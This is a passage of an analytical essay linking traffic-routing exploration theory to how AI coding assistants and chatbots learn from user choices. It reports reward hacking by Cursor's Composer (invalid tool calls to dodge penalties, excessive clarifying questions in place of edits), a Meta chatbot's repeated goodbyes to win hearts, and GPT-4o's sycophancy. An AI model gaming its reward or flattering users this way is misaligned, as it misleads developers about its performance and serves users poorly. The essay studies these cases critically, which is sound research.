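The price of anarchy is a worst case, so one bad example can make it large or even infinite, and that example may depend on conditions that no city has.

A ratio also leaves out the size of the loss. Ten minutes instead of one and ten seconds instead of one both give a ratio of 10, but only the first would matter much to a driver. The bound depends on ρ, which the planner chooses. With two-minute slots, ρ = 0.99 means that a minute saved 2.3 hours from now counts half as much as a minute saved now. Someone who cares about next week's drivers as much as today's would use a much higher ρ and get a much larger bound for the same roads.

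For a platform deciding whether to change its recommendations, the average loss under realistic conditions is more useful. The evidence on this is thinner.

### Average losses in simulations

Li and Duan first simulate invented roads, averaging over 50 long runs. The safe road starts at 100 and two uncertain roads start at 105. Each uncertain road has a coefficient of 0 in the good state and 2 in the bad one, a hazard belief of 0.5, and a 99% chance of staying in its current state. At ρ = 0.99, with one driver per slot, the myopic policy costs more than 10 times as much as the optimal one. The ratio falls with more uncertain roads or fewer drivers. On a longer route with three intermediate stops, it reaches 18 in one setting.

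These are averages over random runs, not over typical roads. The expected coefficient of 1 and the nearly equal starting times are taken from the worst case.

The ratio of more than 10 also looks too high for the stated settings. There is a 25% chance that both uncertain roads start in the bad state, and it then takes 50 slots on average before either improves. Until then, each driver takes the safe road at a cost of about 100. This case alone adds about 840 to the expected discounted cost, even for a planner who can see every road's condition. The myopic policy's total is 10,000, so for the ratio to exceed 10, the planner's total would have to be below 1,000, leaving less than about 160 for all other costs.

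The simulations based on real traffic produce smaller losses. For Shanghai, Li and Duan use the Baidu data described earlier to simulate 100 runs of 202 minutes each. The drivers travel from the main railway station to Shanghai Tower by way of the Bund at a weekend peak hour, with two possible routes on each half of the trip. With ρ and λ both at 0.95, the myopic policy's cost is more than twice the optimal policy's, compared with a theoretical bound of about 19 times.

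For Beijing, Li and Duan use holiday traffic between the Palace Museum and the National Stadium. Three routes connect the two, made up of nine roads, four of which have changeable conditions. Among these four, Jianxiang Bridge is in its bad state 94% of the time and Beiheyuan Street only 11%. About 121 cars arrive every five minutes. Across 50 simulated runs of 155 minutes each, at ρ = 0.98, the myopic policy costs around 90% more than the optimal one.

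| Simulation | Discounting and arrivals | Lower bound on the price of anarchy | Average ratio under myopic routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented roads | ρ = 0.99, one driver per slot | 100 | above 10 |
| Shanghai | ρ = 0.95, λ = 0.95 | about 19 | above 2 |
| Beijing | ρ = 0.98, about 121 cars per slot | below 1.96 | about 1.9 |

The average loss is roughly a tenth of what the bound suggests in the first two simulations, but almost equal to it in Beijing. An average should not normally come so close to a worst case, so the Beijing result is another sign that the many-arrivals formula understates the worst case.

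A doubling of travel times would be enormous for a real city, and there are reasons to doubt it. The data determine how the roads behave, but the drivers and the app are simulated. The traffic model also makes travel times too sensitive to drivers' choices. In the Shanghai experiment, the safe route from the station to the Bund starts at 25 minutes, and its coefficient of about 0.6 means the trip would drop to about 15 minutes if nobody joined the route for one two-minute slot. Because each choice affects the next driver so much, a planner has unrealistically good opportunities to improve on selfish routing.

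It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from too little learning. Li and Duan repeat the Beijing simulation with different discount factors. The myopic policy's cost is more than 1.9 times the optimal policy's at ρ = 1 and more than 1.2 times at ρ = 0. When ρ is 0, later drivers don't count, so information about the roads has no future value. A loss of at least 20% must therefore come from drivers crowding each other within the same slot. The rest combines missed information with the delays that drivers cause to those who come after them. Giving the myopic drivers perfect knowledge of every road's condition and measuring the remaining loss could separate the two, but neither paper reports such a test.

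## How do deployed assistants learn from what users choose?

The losses in the traffic experiments come from simulated drivers and a simulated app. Some AI assistants already learn from real users' choices, and a few developers have described in detail what their assistant offers, what it records and how quickly the results feed back into the model.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Each time, the model either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. Cursor records whether the programmer accepts a suggestion that appears, but it gets no feedback on suggestions the model didn't show, whether it showed a different one or nothing at all.

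Jackson and colleagues train Tab with a policy gradient method, a type of reinforcement learning. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing no suggestion. The real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The method needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being updated. Cursor therefore has to release a version and collect reactions to it before it can compute the next update. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, or roughly 25 to 33 million requests. Each update uses only reactions to what the latest version showed, so if the model almost stops making some kind of suggestion, that kind almost disappears from the training data within hours.

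The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stays the same, total acceptances rise by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.011).

The published figures fit two explanations. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, while the new one makes 79 and they again accept about 30. The new model may have dropped 21 suggestions that nobody wanted and changed nothing else, which would by itself raise the acceptance rate by 27%. Or programmers might have accepted 6 of those 21, and the model made up for the loss by replacing some ambitious suggestions with safer ones, such as finishing the current line. This second case would be narrowing, a fall in the variety of what the model offers.

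Records of past suggestions can help distinguish good filtering from the loss of useful suggestions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, by Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams (2026), describes such a check for Copilot, a competing assistant. The teams run each new model on recorded situations in which programmers accepted or rejected an earlier model's suggestion, and count how often the new model stays silent. Silence is probably good filtering where programmers rejected the earlier suggestion, and probably a loss where they accepted it. Jackson and colleagues don't report such a comparison for Tab. The check also can't cover suggestions that the earlier model never showed.

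### What counts as a rejection?

An acceptance rate also depends on which suggestions developers count. *Diff Diffusion* (2026), which tests an edit-prediction model in a working code editor, reports that programmers accepted 23.8% of the suggestions that appeared on screen, excluding those they rejected after too short a display.

Copilot's developers count dismissed suggestions, which the programmer actively closes, separately from ignored ones. The difference matters because a programmer who keeps typing may not have read the suggestion.

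Even dismissals depend partly on how the editor displays suggestions. In one experiment, the Microsoft teams changed the editor so that ignored suggestions stopped reappearing in a different form, but kept the same model. Dismissals per user fell by 22%, with no significant change in acceptances. A model trained directly on dismissals would therefore have received a different reward for the same suggestions after the change.

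### Cursor Composer

Cursor has since extended its approach to Composer, a coding agent that can read files, run commands and edit code in response to a written request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

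Cursor usually gets users' feedback on the agent's response within an hour, but it never learns what they would have thought of a different solution to the same problem. In an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest and were published without margins of error.

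The more informative results are two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better reward in a way its developers didn't intend. In the first, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. In effect, the model's own output determined which failures reached the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

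In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, but asking a question instead could not. Some of the questions were useful, since requests are often ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too many. The rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

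This resembles Tab's reward of 0 for making no suggestion, except that Cursor chose Tab's threshold deliberately. In both systems, the developer also learns less when the model makes fewer edits, because users can't keep or delete an edit that the model never made. Cursor caught the problem because it affected the overall editing rate. If the model wrongly avoided only one unusual kind of edit, that rate would hardly change.

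Cursor expects user feedback on Composer to arrive more slowly as the agent takes on longer tasks and users check in only every few hours. But it also expects the feedback to be clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Chatbot users give explicit feedback much less often. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the Love Reaction, a heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a response. About 0.1% of responses get one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they were somewhat better than thumbs-up ratings at predicting whether a new user would still be active in the second week.

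The researchers first trained a reward model on a million responses to predict the probability of a heart. A response without one counted as a negative example, although many people who like an answer presumably never leave a heart. To keep negative examples from overwhelming the positive ones, they raised the share of responses with hearts to 10%.

They then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 language model. For each prompt, the model wrote four candidate responses, and training moved it towards the one the reward model scored highest. Users never saw these candidates, so the quality of this step depended on how well the reward model could score responses that had no user feedback.

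Besides predicted hearts, the researchers optimised for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3, using reward models trained on expert judgements. They compared three weights for the predicted hearts and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million responses | Change in average helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
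|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The two increases in hearts, 9.7% and 28%, are small in absolute terms. The 9.7% increase could be close to zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million responses. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts.

The goodbyes are another case of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This could also reduce later feedback, because a user who leaves early doesn't write the next message, which might have shown whether the answer helped.

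Before this training, the reward model had looked very reliable because, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But none of those versions had learned to maximise the score. In the new A/B test, the score still predicted which version would get more hearts, but nobody could tell from the score that some of those hearts came from unnecessary goodbyes.

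Meta's loop also corrected itself much more slowly than Cursor's. Each training run took one to two days, during which the model learned from predicted hearts. Real users could react to its new behavior only once the A/B test began.

### Choosing between two answers

A heart gives no information about what else the chatbot could have written. Some services therefore show users two answers to the same question and ask which is better. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public French government website of the same name, where two anonymous models answer side by side. Visitors can react to individual messages or vote for the response they prefer, and the site then reveals which models they were using. It collects the reactions and votes as French-language preference data.

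Developers usually use such choices to train a reward model. In the standard version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. If A scores one point higher than B, people should choose it 73% of the time. Han and colleagues' helpfulness reward model learned in this way from experts' choices.

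A comparison provides more information than a reaction to a single answer, because the user also saw the answer they rejected. But the Bradley–Terry model learns only from differences between answers. If both are poor, the better one still wins, and the data contain nothing about a much better third answer that nobody saw.

In the compar:IA data that *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analyses, visitors cast a final vote in only 36% of conversations and reacted to at least one message in only 13%. According to the same study, features other than accuracy influence these preferences, most prominently the length of an answer.

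### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI uses side-by-side comparisons to help decide whether to release a new version of ChatGPT. It gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their preferences, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and patterns of use. In April 2025, these signals supported an update that the company withdrew within days.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update included several changes, one of which was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback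 can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, so the company released it. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

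More exploration would probably not have prevented this. OpenAI tested the new model on users before releasing it, and they responded well, but their immediate approval was a poor measure of whether the answers were good for them. Trying more flattering answers on more people would mainly have produced more approval.

The same applies to Meta's goodbyes. A developer that explores too little doesn't learn how users would react to an option, but in these two cases the developers knew the reaction and gave it too much weight. The two problems can occur together, and both can go unnoticed while the score rises.

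### Learning from replies and edits

Users reveal more when they reply in their own words. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn from follow-up messages without ratings. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains about the extra words.

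The method gives the same model the original question again, this time together with the complaint, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its first answer. The training signal for a token is

log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it).

If the complaint cuts a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.05, the signal is log(0.25), or about −1.4, and training makes that token less likely. Tokens that become more likely get a positive signal. A single message can therefore penalise the unnecessary words without penalising the "yes", which a thumbs-down can't do.

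The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with OpenAI's models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. The gains were mostly small, and one model got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. The method can thus learn from real conversations, but the researchers tested its continual version only with simulated users.

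Feedback here is still selective. The researchers started with a curated subset of about 20,000 WildChat conversations but had to leave out roughly 6,000 in which the user never replied. Some of those users may have been satisfied, and others may have given up. However, other models wrote the answers in WildChat, so the four small models could learn from reactions to answers they would rarely have written themselves.

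A user's edit to a draft is more useful to a developer than a click on "accept" or "reject" because it shows a better response that the assistant didn't offer. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies records that hold the context, the assistant's response and the user's edits. A developer can use these records to train the model to write the edited text directly or to prefer it to the original. The developer can also give the model a penalty that grows with the amount of editing the user has to do.

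GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train AI models on interactions from users of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. The data include outputs that programmers accept or modify, the code around the cursor, and ratings. Business and enterprise customers are exempt.

Code editors have a further advantage, because programmers write code whether or not the assistant suggests anything. In part of the training data for Copilot's new model, a simulator replays a recorded editing session, and the programmer's next edit serves as the correct answer. The model can therefore learn about edits that no earlier version proposed. In the reinforcement learning stage, a separate language model judges its suggestions, so a suggestion can earn a reward without any user seeing it. Users' reactions come in later, through A/B tests that last 5 to 14 days. This loop is far slower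 than Tab's, but it depends less on what the current model shows.

Researchers can also simulate users' reactions to options they never saw. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant writes a draft, predicts how the user will respond and revises the draft before showing it. To train the predictions, the researchers have a simulated user reply to each discarded draft. These replies can replace the missing feedback only to the extent that the simulated user responds like a real one. Jackson and colleagues say they trained Composer on real users to avoid this kind of modelling error.

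### Where these systems already explore

All of these systems explore by trying some options that don't look best, most commonly through random sampling. A language model usually draws its output at random, so even unlikely outputs appear occasionally.

Tab shows both the strength and the weakness of this. Suppose that in a certain situation the model shows a particular suggestion with probability q and otherwise stays silent, and that programmers would accept the suggestion with probability p. With Cursor's simplified reward, a policy gradient update shifts the log-odds of showing the suggestion, on average, in proportion to

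q(1 − q)(p − 0.25).

If programmers would accept the suggestion half the time, the pull toward making it is always positive, so training should eventually bring the suggestion back even if the model has almost stopped making it. But the pull is 25 times weaker at q = 0.01 than at q = 0.5, because there are so few trials to learn from.

Tab's high volume of requests makes up for some of this. If a situation accounts for one request in a thousand, a suggestion with a probability of one in 10,000 gets about 40 trials a day. If the situation accounts for one request in a million, the same suggestion gets one trial every 25 days. The model can generalise from similar situations to rare ones, which helps. Jackson and colleagues don't say how much randomness the released model keeps.

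Sampling also doesn't target the options the model has the least evidence about. As with Cursor's reward, a low estimate has the same effect however much evidence supports it.

An agent can explore more freely in simulated sessions because a failed attempt doesn't waste a user's time. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which the agent attempts each coding problem several times from the same starting point and is updated by comparing the results. Both its average score and its best score among several attempts rose during training. This is some evidence that the agent found new solutions and didn't just repeat its usual ones more often, although the simulated sessions couldn't show how users would have reacted to the new solutions.

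A/B tests explore by giving some real users a whole new model, so those users get worse help if the new model is worse. When the Microsoft teams replaced Copilot's two existing models with a single new one, programmers in the test group dismissed 12% more suggestions, and the amount of accepted code still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13%. The teams then changed how the editor used the model, and in the next test neither measure was significantly worse than before.

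These tests also cover only selected models. Microsoft first runs each candidate model on 19 cases based on earlier failures, then on larger benchmarks and with its own staff, so a model that does badly at these stages never reaches the public. An A/B test measures the average effect of everything that changed, so it can show that one version is better overall without showing whether either version wrongly withholds a particular suggestion.

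Showing two answers at once is a gentler way to explore, since a user who dislikes one can use the other, though they have more to read. But if both answers are random draws from the same model, a kind of answer with a 1% probability appears in only about 2% of comparisons. Pairing different models, as compar:IA does, can show users answers that one of the models would almost never produce.

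## How well does the routing model fit an assistant?

Random sampling and side-by-side comparisons occasionally test unusual answers. Whether assistants need to test them more often depends partly on how far the routing results apply to assistants, so it helps to compare the two systems part by part.

| Routing model | AI assistant | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A road without drivers produces no reports | A response that nobody sees produces no reactions | Exact |
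| Safe path | Familiar response or, in Tab, no suggestion | Exact for no suggestion, which always earns 0; loose for a familiar response, whose value is also an estimate |
| Stochastic path | Untested kind of response | Loose: there is no fixed list of kinds, and some resemble each other |
| The road's state changes | Users, their projects and the model change | Loose: the developer controls some of these changes |
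| Hazard belief | Estimated chance of acceptance | Loose: the estimate leaves out how certain it is |
| Traveller's report | User's choice | Loose: a choice is a judgement, while a travel time is a measurement |
| Selfish driver | Developer who trains on immediate reactions | Loose: the developer also benefits from later use |
| Drivers slow each other down | – | Mostly missing in assistants |
| – | Users' tastes change with what they see | Missing in the routing model |

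Neither the routing model nor an assistant gets feedback from untried options, but the estimate that keeps an option untried works differently in each. When a road has two possible states, the belief about its hazard determines both the expected travel time and how much a trip could reveal. An assistant's estimate of the chance that an option will be accepted determines only the expected reward.

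Some assistants don't explicitly estimate the chance that a user will accept a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues mention that GitHub Copilot in 2022 used a small separate model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the model's score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's developers guess that this score estimated the chance of acceptance. They presume that their own model, Tab, represents something similar internally, or at least whether the chance exceeds 25%, but they don't train it to report a number.

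In Li and Duan's 2025 model, the belief about an empty road drifts towards its long-run average over time, which often brings drivers back. An assistant's low estimate has no such tendency to recover. It changes when training on other suggestions happens to affect it, or when the developer starts again from a new model. In this respect, an assistant is closer to the 2024 model, in which the belief about an empty road stays the same.

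### A constructed example

Suppose Tab could make a new kind of suggestion, such as renaming a badly named variable throughout a file. There is a 20% chance that programmers would accept it 60% of the time, and an 80% chance that they would accept it only 10% of the time. This example is made up, except for Cursor's rewards of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection.

The mean acceptance rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. The expected reward for showing the suggestion is therefore 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the myopic rule never shows it.

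Now suppose that the developer shows it ten times, and that this is enough to reveal which type it is. The expected loss from the ten trials is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If programmers like the suggestion, the gain on each later occasion is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. If they don't, Tab goes back to showing nothing, and the gain is 0. The expected gain on each later occasion is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07, so the expected gain over eight later occasions is 0.56, which exceeds the 0.5 lost in testing. Testing is therefore worthwhile if the situation comes up at least 18 times in total.

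Ten trials wouldn't always reveal whether a suggestion is good or bad. The best rule is to keep the suggestion if programmers accept it at least four times out of ten. A good suggestion has about a 95% chance of passing this test, and a bad one has about a 1% chance. These errors reduce the gain per later occasion from 0.07 to about 0.065, which leaves the break-even point at 18.

A developer who can react after every trial breaks even sooner. If programmers accept the suggestion on its first trial, the probability that it is the good type rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and its expected acceptance rate rises to 40%, so the myopic rule now keeps showing it. A single trial loses 0.05 expected acceptances and gains at least 0.03 on each later occasion, so it yields a net gain from the third occasion on. But a developer who gives up after one rejection misses 40% of the good suggestions.

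Testing takes much longer to break even when programmers are less likely to like the suggestion. If that probability is 0.01 instead of 0.2, ten trials lose a total of 1.45, each later occasion gains only 0.0035, and the break-even point moves from 18 occasions to 425.

A system's exploration deficit is the long-run value it loses by exploring less than the socially optimal policy. With the original numbers and 1,000 occasions, the ten-trial test earns 990 × 0.07 − 0.5 = 68.8 more than the myopic rule, about as much as 92 accepted suggestions. The deficit is at least that large, since a better test could earn more. The price of anarchy would be useless here because the myopic rule earns exactly 0, so any gain makes the ratio infinite.

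### Users rarely get in each other's way

The drivers in Li and Duan's model over-explore because they ignore the delay they cause each other. An assistant's users hardly ever affect each other this way. A suggestion is no less useful to one programmer because another has accepted it.

The over-exploration result therefore mostly does not apply to assistants, and the 2018 model without congestion, in *Recommending Paths*, fits them better. It implies that an assistant's optimal policy shows every suggestion the myopic policy would, plus some others.

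There are exceptions. If an assistant gives the same opening sentence to a thousand applicants for one job, each use makes the sentence less valuable to the other applicants.

The large worst case doesn't depend on congestion. *Recommending Paths* proves that the price of anarchy in its model is exactly 1/(1 − ρ), the same as Li and Duan's lower bound with a driver in every slot. But the proof again relies on a road that looks slow only because of a tiny chance of an enormous delay, and this can't occur under Cursor's simplified reward. A rejected suggestion lowers the reward by only 0.25, so a suggestion looks bad only if programmers would probably reject it.

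This limits how much Tab can lose by never testing one suggestion. In the worst case, there is a probability of just under 0.25 that programmers would always accept the suggestion, and otherwise they would never accept it. Knowing which is true would gain just under 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, per occasion, which is about a quarter of the reward for a suggestion that everybody accepts. The 0.07 in the constructed example is more than a third of this maximum, so the example is fairly favourable to testing.

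Agents that can delete files or send emails are closer to the case in the proof, because their rare mistakes can be very harmful. But a failed trial would also cause damage, and the developer may have good reasons to avoid it that a sum of discounted costs doesn't include.

### The developer decides what to show

A navigation app can recommend a route, but it can't make drivers take it. *Recommending Paths* finds that if drivers can see all past reports, they choose exactly as they would under a myopic platform, even when the platform recommends the socially optimal route. Much of the routing literature is therefore about persuading drivers. Cursor doesn't need to persuade programmers to accept a suggestion, because it gets data from any suggestion Tab shows, even one the programmer rejects.

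Under-exploration can still occur if the developer is short-sighted. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, list several reasons platforms avoid exploring. Exploration can burden current users for the benefit of future ones, which may seem unfair. It also makes the system more complex, so it needs engineering work and support within the company. Both reasons apply to an assistant's developer.

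However, an assistant's developer has a much stronger interest in exploring than a driver does. The driver who tries the back road may never use it again, while Cursor benefits whenever any of its users gets a better suggestion. The developer also doesn't have to wait long, because a situation that accounts for one in a million of Tab's requests comes up about 400 times a day. At that rate, 18 occasions pass in little more than an hour. With discounting, the ten-trial test is worthwhile if ρ is above about 0.92 per occasion, and ρ would be practically 1 for a company that plans even a few weeks ahead.

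"Anarchy" is therefore a poor description of the loss in an assistant. If a developer leaves good suggestions untested, the more likely causes are that its training objective counts only immediate reactions and that it doesn't know which of countless possible suggestions to test. Conflict between the person who explores and the people who benefit isn't the main cause, although the current user does put up with some distraction.

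### Several suggestions at once

A driver can take only one road, but an assistant can show several options together, so testing a new one burdens the user less. If the assistant shows an untested suggestion next to a familiar one, a user who dislikes the new suggestion can choose the other and lose only the time spent reading it.

Feedback is still selective, as in the model of *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (2026), where a platform recommends several items and receives users' scores only for those. If an assistant always shows the three responses with the highest estimates, the fourth produces no data, just like a road nobody takes. Showing more responses helps exploration only if the developer reserves a place for an uncertain one, or if the options differ for some other reason.

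The options an assistant offers may not differ much from one another. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) describes an exploratory study of an assistant that suggests three replies to hateful posts. Participants said choosing among the three was important to their sense of agency, but they often described the suggestions as generic.

A choice among three replies is also harder to interpret than a choice to accept or reject one. Someone who picks the first reply might have accepted either of the others on its own. If the developer counts the others as rejected, a good but unfamiliar option can get a low estimate because it appeared beside a slightly better one.

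### Learning about one suggestion from another

In the routing models, a report on one uncertain road gives no information about the others. A language model generalises from some suggestions to others, so it may learn that a suggestion is good without ever offering it.

Slivkins and colleagues study when this is enough for a greedy (myopic) algorithm. Their algorithm starts with a list of possible reward patterns, one of which is true. Each pattern gives an average reward for every option. Suppose the options are short completions and large rewrites, and their acceptance rates add up to 100% in every pattern. If programmers accept 40% of the short completions, the algorithm can infer that they would accept 60% of the rewrites.

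Now suppose the algorithm doesn't know the true rates, which are still 40% for short completions and 60% for rewrites. The list also contains a false pattern, with 40% for short completions and 20% for rewrites. Both patterns fit every reaction to a short completion equally well. If the algorithm settles on the false one, it shows only short completions. The resulting 40% rate matches the false pattern, so the algorithm keeps showing them.

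Slivkins and colleagues call such a false pattern a decoy. Its best option performs exactly as the pattern predicts, but another option is better. They prove that without a decoy, the greedy algorithm's total regret grows only logarithmically, so its average loss shrinks towards zero. If there is a decoy, the algorithm has some chance of choosing the decoy's option forever after trying each option once. This chance can be very small, but decoys are common. For example, they exist in almost all cases where rewards depend linearly on an option's features and every user is alike. When users vary, the greedy algorithm can sometimes avoid getting stuck.

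These theorems don't apply directly to a language model, because nobody can give it a list of patterns that is certain to contain the true one. But they suggest testing whether reactions to the displayed suggestions are enough to distinguish a good hidden suggestion from a bad one. They probably are when the hidden suggestion is a slightly longer version of a familiar completion, but when it is a new kind of suggestion, the same reactions may be consistent with its being good or bad. Generalising from those reactions can even make the model's estimates less accurate. For example, if programmers reject several clumsy rewrites, the model may also lower its estimate of good rewrites that it has never shown.

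### Testing without real users

Developers can test a suggestion on recorded sessions or simulated users without inconveniencing real users, whereas a city can't easily find out how fast a road is without sending a car down it.

Such a test doesn't have to be very accurate. In the constructed example, the myopic rule starts showing the suggestion once the probability that the suggestion is the good type exceeds 0.3. Suppose a simulated user approves 80% of good suggestions and 40% of bad ones. After one approval, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.32), or one third. The expected acceptance rate becomes 27%, so the rule shows the suggestion to real users without any deliberate exploration.

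Developers most need simulated users for suggestions that real users have never seen, but those simulations are the hardest to check. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) addresses this problem for coding agents by building simulated users from recorded sessions and testing whether they both repeat what the real user did and respond sensibly when the agent behaves differently. Its simulator did at least as well as a competing one at repeating the user's behavior, and did best at responding to changes in the agent's. But all the simulators did worse in conversations with several turns than in single exchanges. Some, including the paper's own, often asked for work that the real user had never requested, such as another round of checks.

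Simulated users can also react to irrelevant features of an assistant. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulator completed 62.8% of its workflows when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant also repeated the details of what it had just tried. The simulator was using these replies as a memory, so a developer comparing the two styles would have overrated the second. Once the simulator kept track of its own history, the assistant's style made little difference, and the standard deviation of completion rates across five styles fell from 12.4 percentage points to 2.0.

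One could run several simulators and distrust the results on which they disagree. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, tested this with six language models that simulated survey answers from 12 countries. Disagreement predicted wrong estimates fairly well when the models compared two groups, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.71 for the answers of a single group. An error that all the models share causes no disagreement, though it cancels out in a comparison if it affects both groups equally.

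Zerhoudi compared groups of people rather than suggestions, but the same logic should apply. Simulated programmers who overrate every suggestion may still rank two familiar ones correctly. But if they all underrate unfamiliar suggestions, the error won't cancel out when a developer compares a new kind with an old one. Simulated users are therefore most useful for choosing what to try on real users, and are a weak basis for ruling anything out.

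### Users can ask for something else

Chatbot users can ask for a shorter answer or a different approach. This lets them give feedback on a kind of response the assistant would never have offered, much like a driver who ignores the app and takes the back road.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) includes this possibility in a simulation of recommender systems. Users pick an item from the recommended list with a probability called the adoption rate. Otherwise, they choose from a separate set of candidates according to their own tastes. If the adoption rate is 99% and every independent choice is the untested option, ten trials take 1,000 occasions on average, without any exploration by the developer. If only one in a hundred independent choices is that option, ten trials take 100,000 occasions.

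The people who ask for an option also presumably like it more than average, so their reactions would make the estimate for everyone else too high. And nobody asks for an option they haven't thought of, though an untested suggestion could be most valuable in that case.

Users who ask for a different kind of suggestion don't always get one. Participants in the counterspeech study observed that requests for sarcastic, witty or fact-based replies often had little effect on the suggestions. If a user asks for sarcasm, gets another polite reply and rejects it, the developer learns nothing about sarcasm. Tab has no box for requesting a different kind of suggestion, though programmers can type the code they want, and a developer could learn from that. Of the assistants described earlier, tools that make suggestions unprompted therefore fit the routing model best, and chatbots fit it less well.

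### Acceptance may be the wrong measure

In the routing model, a driver reports the travel time or the road's condition, which is what later drivers care about. An assistant's user reports a choice or a rating, which may not reflect how much the assistant helped. When it doesn't, as with the GPT-4o update, more exploration doesn't solve the problem.

A Microsoft Research experiment from October 2026 illustrates the problem. Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *The AI Feature That Helped Most Got Rated Least Helpful* (2026) summarises the study, by Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues. They analysed data from 297 people who each wrote two policy essays with an AI assistant. For the first essay, about half used a version that began by asking about their goal and then about how to break down the task, while the rest used an ordinary assistant.

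The people who had to answer these questions wrote better essays, by 0.29 standard deviations. On the second essay, when nobody got the questions, their essays were still better by 0.21 standard deviations. About three days later, 64.6% of them remembered the topic of the first essay, compared with 45.6% of the others. Yet they rated the assistant as less helpful, felt less in control and reported a higher workload.

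The evidence is not very strong. The study wasn't preregistered, and the language model that judged the essays agreed only moderately with human raters. About half of the people in the follow-up had no scored recall result. The study also measured ratings after the task, not whether people would accept or keep using the assistant. Still, a developer who tested both versions and trained on the ratings would have dropped the one that produced better essays. In the routing model, this is like trying the uncertain road, getting an unfavourable report, and then avoiding that road even though it was faster.

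Other writing studies suggest something similar. According to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), Dhillon and colleagues found in 2024 that suggestions of whole paragraphs improved quality and productivity but reduced writers' satisfaction and their feeling that the text was their own.

*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) measured what share of an AI co-writer's suggestions people accepted when writing about gratitude. Those who accepted a larger share reported a slightly better experience (a correlation of 0.22), but also less ownership and control. The study found no evidence that their well-being improved more. These are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if the assistant aimed for more acceptances.

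People may also accept suggestions without much thought. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), writers had to justify their decisions about an AI's suggestions. Of the 31 reasons they gave for accepting a suggested interpretation, 15 were vague endorsements. Their reasons for rejecting one were often more precise, such as a logical flaw.

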